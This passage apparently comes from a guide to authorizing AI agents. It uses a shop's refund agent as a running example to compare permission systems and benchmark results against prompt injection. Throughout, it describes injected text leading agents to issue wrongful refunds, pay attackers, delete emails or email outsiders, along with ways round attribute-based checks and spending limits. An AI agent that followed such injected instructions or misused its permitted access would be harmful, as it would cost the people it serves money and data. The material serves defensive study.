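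Dana's request doesn't mention order 4417, so the grant has to start with only the first row. The other two rows can be added once a person or program has looked up the order number. That number should come from the ticket system's order field, not from the customer's message, which could name any order.

The spending limit is the smaller of the shop's general limit and what the customer can still get back for the lamp:

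`limit = min($200, $150 − earlier refunds for the lamp) = $150`

The limit on calls matters too, since five refunds of $150 would cost $750. A resent refund with the same unique number should count as the same call.

### Temporary grants

An expiry time ends an abandoned task's access, but 15 minutes is still longer than the agent needs each tool. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the excess by counting, at every step, the permissions an agent has but doesn't need for that step. Suppose the refund takes three steps: read the ticket, read the order, pay. If the agent gets all three permissions at the start, the count is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when first needed and keeps it, the count is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission ends with its step, the count is zero.

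Over 12 simulated workflows, the averages were 26, 13 and 0. The zero follows from the design, because the researchers told the system exactly what each step needed. They also ran a small, old model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task in which a message asked the agent to send a second email to an outsider. The agent sent this email in all nine attacked runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with per-step permissions. It completed the required steps every time. A real system would have to work out when each step ends, which is easy for the refund itself because the payments tool records the payment.

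A task may also have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analyzed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft's table and 3% of those built from Google's resource groups, at least two grants were sufficient and neither contained the other. For example, an agent can read a project's description in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, some of which change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across many more services. Which is safer depends on whether the company worries more about damage or leaks.

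Xu also had six current models choose among grants that were sufficient for the task. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, the models picked a grant that couldn't be reduced, but in 22% another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Rules written by people

A person who knows the task can write the rules directly. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that turns such rules into signed permits for individual tool calls. Its sample rule for payments allows one call within 30 seconds, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance. The recipient can't come solely from untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read. The agent must also state an approved purpose, but this offers less protection than the check on the recipient, because the model supplies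 the purpose and a misled agent could state "pay a bill".

This approach depends on the policy author to choose the right limits and correctly label which data is trustworthy. Nobody can approve a wider grant during a task, so the author has to change the policy. If a rule is too strict, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try another way.

In AgentCap, each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. With the default settings, one refusal reduces the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the sample payment rule requires at least 0.8. A single mistaken refusal could block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. After three refusals in a row, the system suspends the agent.

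Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Kodathala also used, with 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks. They also used InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, with 1,054 attacks and 51 ordinary tasks. They wrote the policies from the descriptions of the tools and user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. Each figure comes from a single run:

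| Benchmark | Model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap (%) | Utility under attack, without → with (%) | Loss of utility without attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0 | 75.7 → 75.0 | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0 | 73.0 → 65.4 | 5.9 |

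Some of the remaining attacks only made the agent write text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't restrict, or a value from a field that nobody had labeled untrusted. A person writing rules for hundreds of tools could easily make both mistakes.

### Rules compiled from written policy

Many companies already have written procedures for their staff. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn such a document into rules. The model matches each clause to a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared, such as "the user has not confirmed this action". It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most attempts. Ordinary code then checks them for defects. While the agent is running, the system applies the rules without a language model and doesn't treat the agent's own statements as facts.

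The checks are necessary because the model often produces rules that can't work. A retail policy required staff to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Defects of this general kind affected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. In a separate trial with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

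They tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. They used a separate set of handwritten rules to measure how many of the agent's database changes broke the policy. With the compiled rules in force, that share fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Airline task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, but neither change was statistically significant. The airline agent became significantly more reliable when it had to succeed on the same task two, three or four times.

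AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas. The results with the same model were:

| Area | Attack success, without → with NOMOS (%) | Utility without attacks, without → with NOMOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5 → 0 | 79.2 → 70.8 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5 → 0 | 90.5 → 14.3 |
| Travel | 10.0 → 3.6 | 75.0 → 70.0 |
| Office work | 7.3 → 0 | 87.5 → 65.0 |

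The Slack agent became almost useless because its legitimate tasks often involve opening a link or messaging a channel that it finds by reading. The rules allowed only targets the user had named, so they blocked these tasks along with the attacks.

The zero for banking also excludes some harmful payments. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent money requested in the injected text, but to someone already in the account's payment history. The policy allowed payments to known payees, and the benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost $41,250 in total. Four payments made up $40,000 of that, all during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The rule meant to block unrequested changes treated any payment to a known payee as requested.

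A similar weakness let the Llama agent delete 37 of the user's emails across eight office-work runs. The rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change, not whether they had asked to delete those emails.

NOMOS treats the written policy, the list of conditions and the data that tools return as trusted. To widen access, a company has to change the policy or the compiled rules. If the compiler misses a clause, nothing enforces it, and no error appears. The retail clauses it missed include one the shop needs, which restricts where refunds may go.

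### Rules generated for each task

The third approach has a language model write a new policy for each request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the model the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside data. For Dana's request, the first policy might allow the agent only to read ticket 812. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. A solver compares each new policy *P′* with the current policy *P*, where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows:

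`if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), apply the update; otherwise, ask for approval`

Lowering the refund limit from $200 to $150 would take effect automatically. Adding permission to make refunds on order 4417 would need approval, and so would adding order 5120 in response to a customer who demanded it in a message. An update that removes one permission and adds another also needs approval. The solver can prove that an update widens access, but the approver has to judge whether the task requires it. The approver can be a person or a setting that accepts or refuses all such updates. A company can also set fixed rules, such as the shop's $200 limit, that no generated policy can override.

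Progent trusts the user's request and the approver. If the generated policy is too narrow, the agent gets an error and has to find another way or obtain a wider policy. If it is too broad, an attack that stays within it succeeds.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the share of successful AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Across the ten scenarios in Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same. To imitate a careless user, the tests automatically approved every policy update that gave the agent more access. The low attack rates therefore came from the model mostly proposing sensible policies, even when the data it read contained attacks, and not from a user refusing bad updates.

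The first policy, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval. The AgentDojo figures exclude two attacks that tried to make the agent recommend a different hotel, because Shi and colleagues considered them outside Progent's purpose. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

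### Direct comparisons

The results above come from different models, tasks and scoring, so they don't show which system is best. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap and Progent on the same 949 AgentDojo attacks. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks and Progent 68.0%. Under attack, the figures were 74.9% and 59.6%. AgentCap also had the lower attack success rate with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Progent's policies often allowed only argument values predicted from the request, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

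AgentCap had an advantage in this comparison because its authors had read the benchmark's user tasks before writing the rules, whereas Progent had to write each policy when the request arrived. Progent's attack success rate with GPT-4o must also have been above AgentCap's 5.1%, much higher than the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from the two hotel attacks that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao put back.

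In a second comparison, Yu, Kim and Choi ran Progent on the banking tasks with Gemma. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time with Progent and never with NOMOS. Utility without attacks was 62.5% with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS, but with only 16 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so the generated policy couldn't restrict the recipient. NOMOS had the benefit of a policy that its authors had revised after watching the agent do legitimate banking tasks.

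*Bounded Agents* (2026) gave Progent handwritten policies and compared it with another system on the same model. Both had an attack success rate of zero, and their utility differed by less than two percentage points. This suggests the source of the rules matters more than the software that enforces them. For the shop, where refunds follow a few predictable patterns, handwritten rules with values filled in from the ticket are probably the best choice. Generated policies are more attractive for a general assistant whose tasks can't be listed in advance.

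### Blocked attacks and blocked work

A stricter rule is worth adding if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the work it blocks. Suppose a new rule refuses 2% of legitimate refunds and each refusal takes $5 of staff time to resolve. The rule costs 10 cents per request. If a successful attack costs the shop $200, the rule pays for itself if it prevents at least one attack for every 2,000 requests.

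The harm from blocking an agent's work depends on what happens after the refusal. A support employee can quickly take over a refund that the agent couldn't complete. A refusal halfway through a long task may waste everything the agent has done so far, or leave the task half finished. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring mistaken refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

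### Repeated approval requests

People can't review hundreds of requests carefully, so asking a person about each exception can avoid the choice between security and utility only when there are few exceptions. If Dana handles 40 tickets a day and each takes eight tool calls, approving every call would mean 320 prompts a day, compared with 40 for approving only the refunds.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. A prompt that people almost always accept is a weak defense against the rare harmful request. The figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, though, since most of the requests may have been legitimate.

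Tired users also tend to make temporary permissions permanent. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), an agent needs to find prices in a sales folder, and the user clicks "Always Allow" for its file search tool. Some programs can let the agent search without asking only while it works in one project, but the tool can still search the user's other folders. A better prompt would offer access to the sales folder for this task only.

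Parkinson and colleagues propose charging the agent for extra access instead of asking a person each time. An agent would start with a small set of permissions and a budget that refills over time. Reading might cost 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9. The price would rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination:

`multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)`

One such combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and the ability to change something or contact the outside world. With one of the three, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system would refuse to grant the third, however much budget was left. It would show the model these multipliers for planning its steps, and the model could save budget by giving up permissions it no longer needed.

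This proposal has no test results, and it would cause a problem for the shop's refund agent, which reads customers' messages, looks at their orders and moves money. If order details count as sensitive, the agent could never finish a refund in one session. Sub-agents wouldn't help, because they would inherit the restriction.

### Finding unused permissions

An administrator can use the shop's logs to find grants that are too broad. For each type of task, the administrator compares the permissions the agent had with those it used over, say, 90 days. The unused permissions are candidates for removal. The same comparison works for arguments. If no address change ever involved more than one customer, the tool doesn't need to accept a list of customers.

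Logs record which permissions an agent used, and these aren't always the ones it needed. An agent might need permission to correct tax records only once a year, so 90 days of logs could miss it. An agent may also use a permission often without needing it, if it regularly picks a more powerful tool than the task requires.

Rerunning tasks with less access can settle some of these cases. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that coding agents read, which an attacker can use to make an agent request excessive permissions. The system removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a restricted environment. If the result passes the same tests as before, the task didn't need that permission. An administrator who uses this method should retest after each removal, because if either of two permissions is enough, each will look unnecessary when tested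 alone, but removing both will break the task.

### Testing a tighter policy

Before enforcing a new policy, the shop can apply it to recorded requests and see which ones the policy would have refused. The shop has to use the facts as they were at the time of each request, because someone may have closed or reassigned the tickets since then. Yu, Kim and Choi found a serious mistake this way. A telecom company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before asking a customer to pay it, but the compiled rule did the opposite and blocked payment requests for overdue bills. The rule had passed all the automatic checks for defects, yet it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

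A policy that refuses many recorded requests may still be sound. In the same kind of replay, the airline rules refused five of six bookings in successful conversations, mostly because the agent hadn't asked for a new confirmation before each change. In live tests, the agent could ask again after a refusal, and airline task success didn't fall. Recorded requests can't show how an agent will adapt to refusals, so the shop also needs trial runs with the new policy in force. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a tool for such trials that restricts a coding agent's network, file and system access and compares its success and costs with those of an unrestricted run.

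A replay of too few recorded requests can miss a policy's mistaken refusals. If the policy would have refused none of *n* legitimate requests, its true refusal rate for such requests could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 legitimate refund requests with no refusals, that limit is about 1%.

Next, the shop can run the new policy on live requests in dry-run mode while the old policy stays in force. The tests should also include requests that the new policy must refuse, such as a refund on order 5120 under ticket 812, because a policy that allows everything would pass a test containing only legitimate requests.

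## Authenticated agents that misuse permitted access

A policy can pass every test and still allow a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Suppose the shop refunds a lamp only after the customer sends it back, and relies on the refund agent to check this. Dana gives the agent ticket 812 and asks it to process the return. In the ticket, the customer has written that the warehouse already confirmed the parcel's arrival and that the agent should pay without checking again, but the lamp never left the customer's home. The agent accepts the message and requests a $150 refund on order 4417.

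The policy allows the payments tool to issue the refund because every attribute is correct. The agent's certificate is genuine, and its signed token shows that Dana assigned the agent ticket 812. The ticket concerns order 4417, Dana handles it, and the $150 refund is below the limit.

The shop can close this gap by adding a condition that the warehouse has recorded the return. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a fictional travel agent that an attacker tricks into booking a flight without payment. It similarly recommends that the tools behind the agent look up the payment themselves. But someone has to think of each condition in advance, and a reliable record has to exist. If the customer claims that the lamp arrived broken, the only evidence may be the customer's photo.

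### Hardy's compiler

The misled refund agent is a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

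Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. He argues that no line of its code was at fault. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and give permission to use it. Under this design, the user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file can't make the compiler write there.

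The signed token for ticket 812 does part of the same job by limiting the agent's authority to one order, so the agent can't refund order 5120 even if a message asks it to. The token doesn't prevent the lamp refund, because it covers that order, 4417. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which wrote to the wrong file, the refund agent pays on the right order but for a false reason.

Agents also make the problem harder to trace. At Tymshare, the user supplied the file name as a separate input, which a programmer could follow through the code. Surapani and colleagues point out that an attacker's request now reaches the agent inside a document, email or tool reply, and that the model's response to it is probabilistic.

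### Stolen keys, misled agents and plain mistakes

A wrongful refund can also come from a thief with the agent's key, or from an agent that makes a mistake without any attacker. These cases need different responses:

| | Stolen key | Misled agent | Mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chose the refund | the thief | the model, under the influence of an attacker's text | the model alone |
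| Who sends the request | the thief's program | the genuine agent | the genuine agent |
| Effect of replacing the key | locks the thief out once the old certificate stops working | none | none |
| More useful measures | protected keys, short lifetimes, key-bound tokens | narrower access, facts from trusted records, tracking of untrusted text | narrower access, facts from trusted records, better testing |

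The payments tool can't distinguish a misled agent from a mistaken one, because both send properly signed requests. An investigator would need the text that the agent read. (If someone has secretly changed the agent's prompt or model, attestation may detect it, but here both are the approved versions.)

The main practical difference between an injection and an agent's own mistake is that an attacker can choose the most profitable target and keep trying. Surapani and colleagues add that the damage from an injection depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how sophisticated the injected text is. Narrow grants therefore limit the damage in both cases.

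### Attack rates with real tools

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured how often injected text makes an agent misuse access it really has. They built GrantBox, an isolated environment with ten real MCP servers and 122 tools for managing cloud machines, databases, email, files and personal notes. Most benchmarks use simplified imitation tools.

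A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones. It gave each malicious request a plausible reason, so that the request would seem to belong to the task. The researchers then ran every legitimate request with five randomly chosen attacks, for 500 cases per model in each of two agent designs. In the first, called ReAct, the model chooses each step after reading the previous result. In the second, Plan-and-Execute, it writes a full plan before it starts. The attack success rates were:

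| Model | ReAct (%) | Plan-and-Execute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Average | 90.55 | 79.05 |

Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because they wrote the plan before they read the attacker's text. The models were somewhat more cautious about irreversibly damaging actions, such as deleting data, and sometimes asked for confirmation. Attackers could usually mislead them most easily into less alarming actions, such as marking unfinished tasks as done. An ordinary-sized refund would also look unremarkable.

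These rates are for agents with no added defenses. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether an attack had succeeded. They also didn't test access rules, so the results don't show how many of the attacks a careful policy would have blocked.

There appear to be no published GrantBox results for newer models, but other tests suggest that some newer models resist injections much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results that accompanied Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

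The improvement isn't uniform. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on simulated office work. Without effective restrictions, attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of runs, although half of these runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show that a company can't assume its model will refuse. Even a 2% success rate matters when an attacker can send messages for free.

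### Adding intent to the rules

One response is to add an attribute for what Dana wanted, so that the policy can refuse calls that don't serve her request. ABAC can accept such an attribute, but its value shouldn't come from the agent, and no database records whether a refund matches Dana's intention. Surapani and colleagues warn that a decision may then depend on attributes "produced by the very model it governs".

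Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, give the job to a separate call to a language model. Progent has a model write rules for each task, but in MetaPermit people write the rules once and the model only fills in values. Before each tool call, it receives the user's request, the tool's description, the proposed arguments and the results of earlier calls. It then chooses a value for each of five attributes:

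| Attribute | Possible values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` | true, false | whether the user wants something done or is only talking |
| `intent_clarity` | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | how well the request can be understood |
| `intent_risk` | high, low | whether the action could disclose private data or cause irreversible harm |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | how the tool relates to the user's goal |
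| `intent_input_alignment` | aligned, misaligned | whether the request justifies the arguments |

Ordinary code compares these values with nine rules in order and applies the first that matches:

1. Deny if the user wants no action.
2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
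6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is only supporting.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

These rules allow only eight of the 96 possible combinations of values (2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2), so an auditor can check the entire policy by hand. That would be impossible if a language model output "allow" or "deny" directly.

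In one test case, a user asks an agent to return a friend's overpayment for dinner. The bank data contains a hidden instruction to send money to a different account. Both payments use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool can't distinguish them. MetaPermit marks the second account as misaligned, and rule 4 blocks the payment. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can then pay the friend. In a small test of 70 attacked tasks where MetaPermit had refused calls, agents completed 60% when they received a reason and 50% when they received no message.

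### The MetaPermit results

Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo and an extension called AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended. Together, these gave 1,509 pairs of a legitimate task and an attack. The researchers presented each attack in five standard wordings, for 7,545 cases, and used the same rules throughout. The same model ran the agent and inferred the attributes. With Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the results were:

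| Task area | Attack success, without → with MetaPermit (%) | Utility under attack, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 11.25 → 0 | 65.18 → 77.11 |
| Slack | 48.76 → 0 | 67.43 → 50.10 |
| Travel | 26.71 → 0 | 54.43 → 69.57 |
| Banking | 36.39 → 0 | 70.56 → 65.00 |
| Shopping (AgentDyn) | 27.67 → 0 | 45.11 → 9.33 |
| Daily life (AgentDyn) | 47.10 → 0 | 61.00 → 14.80 |
| GitHub (AgentDyn) | 28.78 → 0 | 69.11 → 19.22 |
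| All cases | 26.49 → 0 | 62.37 → 50.13 |

Overall utility fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. On the four AgentDojo areas, it rose from about 65% to 71%, probably because blocking an injected call let the agent return to its task. On the open-ended tasks, it fell from about 58% to 14%. Some AgentDyn tasks require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties, and the inferring model may classify arguments from these sources as misaligned. NOMOS made a similar mistake with legitimate Slack tasks.

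Two other defenses did worse on the open-ended tasks. CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted data, completed none of them, and IPIGuard, which holds the agent to a planned graph of tool calls, completed between 0.3% and 12%. The results also depended on the agent's model. With MiniMax-M2.7, attacks succeeded in only 2.85% of cases even without a defense, and no malicious call went through with MetaPermit. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 9.01% to 1.50%.

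The inferred values also vary between runs. MiniMax-M2.7 received 50 access requests, 20 times each, and all five attributes were the same in every run for only 6% of the requests. The verdicts varied less, because different values can lead to the same decision under the rules. Still, only 42% of the requests got the same verdict in all 20 runs, compared with 32% when a model decided directly.

Twenty identical verdicts is a demanding standard, because even a request that gets its usual verdict 96% of the time has only about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of getting it 20 times in a row. On average, 90% of MetaPermit's verdicts matched the most common one for that request. One unusual verdict in ten is still a lot for a payments tool, because Dana's legitimate refund could fail for no visible reason, and an attacker whose request fails can try again with slightly different wording.

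### Wrongly inferred attributes

The rules have no access to the request itself, only to the five values. The decision is

`decision = rules(infer(request))`

If the model wrongly marks a payment to an attacker as aligned, the rules receive the same five values as for a legitimate payment and must return the same verdict. A stricter rule that blocked the attacker's payment would also block the legitimate one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rules guarantee the same verdict for the same values but can't check whether those values are true.

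The researchers also tried to corrupt the values directly by adding text to 95 malicious calls that described the attributes and rules and specified which values the model should choose. This lowered the risk rating in 16.8% of cases, but none of the calls got through, because the model still detected that the tool or the arguments didn't fit the user's request. The result is good evidence that the defense stops attacks that change a recipient or a task, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who keeps refining the text, since the test used one prepared approach.

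The paper also states that retrieved text can't affect the first two attributes because they depend only on the user's request. But in the reported tests, a single model call inferred all five values, and its input included the earlier tool results. The first two attributes changed in about 1% to 2% of the 95 cases, although random variation could explain that. Inferring them in a separate call that receives only the request would prevent retrieved text from affecting them.

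The case of the unreturned lamp is harder still, because MetaPermit could allow the refund even with every attribute value correct. Dana wants an action, her request is clear, a refund is high-risk, the refund tool directly serves her goal, and the order and amount match the ticket, so Rule 8 allows it. The refund is wrong because the lamp is not back at the warehouse, and none of the five attributes covers that.

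### Tracking where data came from

A second response is information-flow control, which tracks what information has influenced the agent and restricts what the agent may do after it reads something untrustworthy. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused deputy attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data doesn't influence trusted actions.

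APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, gives each piece of data a label with two parts: the set of people who may read it, *R*, and a level of trust, *t*. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label:

`(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))`

Suppose that only support and payments staff may read order 4417, and that the shop trusts the order record. Anyone may read the customer's message, but the shop treats it as suspicious. After the agent reads both, the agent's label allows only support and payments staff as readers and sets its trust level to suspicious. If the payments tool accepts only trusted requests, it rejects the refund without anyone having to decide whether the message looks like an attack.

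Because labels only become stricter, a refund agent that has to read customers' messages could never pay anyone after reading the first one. APPA therefore offers ways to continue. For example, the agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read the message. The copy may return only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a choice from a short list. The system then discards the copy and everything it has read. The main agent never receives the customer's words, so an instruction hidden in them can't reach it directly.

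The agent can also ask a person or another program to approve a specific call. The approval covers only that call, so the agent can't use approval for a $150 refund on order 4417 to refund order 5120. A policy can also require an earlier event, such as a recorded return, before it permits a refund.

APPA checks the labels before and after each call. The first check includes the data that the tool is about to read. This matters for tools that read and send data in the same call, such as one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. If the first check considered only what the agent had already read, APPA would allow the call and detect the problem only after the email had been sent.

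Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two benchmarks with the three newer models named above. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On the simulated office work, the agents completed 88% to 90% of tasks, compared with 90% to 92.5% without effective restrictions. They completed this many largely because APPA gives them ways to continue. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 56.5% of tasks when the researchers removed the temporary copies, and 35% when they removed APPA's suggestions for resolving a refusal.

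Utility was lower on the other benchmark, at 64% to 77%. On tasks involving stored memory, APPA completed 71 of 150, while a simpler label-tracking setup completed all 150. However, the simpler setup didn't check data passing from memory to the user, and it let 103 of 150 attacks through when the prompt encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions. The 1,320 runs repeat 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks would be.

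APPA needs accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and changes. A gateway can perform the checks, but a company can use the temporary copies only if it controls the text that reaches the model. It may not have that control over an agent it buys from a supplier.

A fixed format also limits the shape of an answer, but the answer can still be false. Suppose the temporary copy has to return a single true-or-false value, `return_received`. The customer's message can still cause it to return `true` even if no return has arrived. If the shop trusts values in this format, the refund goes through. If the shop keeps the value labeled as suspicious, the payments tool refuses the refund, and someone has to check the warehouse record.

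Source labels still improve on ordinary ABAC. They preserve the difference between a return the warehouse recorded and one the customer merely claims, which is lost once both are plain text in a model's input. But the shop still needs a trustworthy source to confirm the return.

### Forty permitted refunds

A policy that checks each call separately can also allow a long series of wrongful refunds. If one person places 40 orders and falsely claims to have returned them all, the agent might issue 40 refunds of $190. Each is below the $200 limit, but together they cost the shop $7,600.

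SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* (2026) describes websites with hidden instructions for agents to pay $1 to $5 in cryptocurrency. The security firm Zscaler, which found the websites, suspects that the attackers chose these amounts to stay within agents' spending limits. In Zscaler's test, four of 26 models paid. The attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested, so there is no clear evidence that the trick has worked outside the test.

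A cumulative limit adds up earlier refunds before it allows another. If the payments tool supplies the day's total as an attribute, the shop can write:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless {
    context has amount && context has refundedToday &&
    context.refundedToday + context.amount <= 1000
};
```

With this $1,000 limit, the tool pays five refunds of $190, for a total of $950, and refuses the sixth. The limit caps the day's loss even if nobody notices the attack. A patient attacker could still take all $7,600 in eight days by collecting five refunds a day.

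The effect of a refund limit depends on whose refunds the tool adds together. If each running copy of the agent has its own limit, 50 copies could pay out $50,000 a day. If the limit is per customer, an attacker can open more accounts to get around it. A single limit for the whole shop is hard to evade, but it will also block honest customers. Dana alone handles 40 tickets a day, so 40 refunds may be normal. An attacker could also use up the shop's limit early in the morning to block everyone else's refunds. The shop will probably need several limits, with the strictest for a single customer or bank account and a looser one for the agent as a whole.

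The total also has to be correct when requests overlap. Suppose the agents have refunded $800 and two copies each request $190 at the same moment. If the tool reads the total for both requests before updating it, each request appears to bring the total to $990, and the shop pays out $1,180 in all. The tool has to check the limit and reserve the money in one step. It should also count a refund whose outcome is unknown, because the bank may have paid even though its reply was lost.

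Cumulative limits work well for money because amounts add up, but they are harder to apply to information. An agent might read a customer's address for one task, the delivery times for another and a note about a holiday for a third. Each reading is legitimate, but together they reveal when the house will be empty. The shop can limit how many records an agent reads in a day, but the number of records doesn't measure what someone could infer from them. Surapani and colleagues judge this the least solved of their seven requirements for agent authorization. In the 89 sources they reviewed, they found no mechanism that limits an agent's combined use of information to what its original task needs.

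Labels can catch some harmful sequences, such as reading a private customer list and then emailing an outsider, because the part of the label that lists permitted readers stays with the data. They wouldn't stop the 40 refunds, since each one could come from a separate session with a new label.

### What a human reviewer can catch

A person can notice details that no rule covers, but only if the approval request includes them. If Dana sees only "Refund $150 on order 4417?", the lamp refund looks like any other. A summary from the misled agent could make matters worse by repeating that the warehouse has confirmed the return. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the request show the exact action and arguments, the limits of the agent's authority, and the sources that influenced the action. For the lamp refund, the payments tool could build the request from its own records and add that the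 only evidence of a return is the customer's message, so Dana would know to ask the warehouse.

An approval threshold has the same weakness as a spending limit. If only refunds above $200 need approval, nobody reviews the 40 refunds of $190. If every refund needs approval, Dana may start to approve them without reading them. The shop could instead require approval when the combined total of refunds reaches a limit, and show the reviewer the whole series. A single refund for a missing parcel looks ordinary, so the reviewer needs to see the series to notice that the refunds all go to the same bank account.

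For refunds below every limit, the shop could review a random sample before it pays. If it checks 5% of refunds, the chance that at least one of the 40 comes up is

`1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%`

By the same calculation, the chance of catching a single wrongful refund is 5%. Both figures assume the reviewer checks the warehouse record and recognizes the fraud. When the customer's photo is the only evidence, a reviewer may be misled as easily as the agent.
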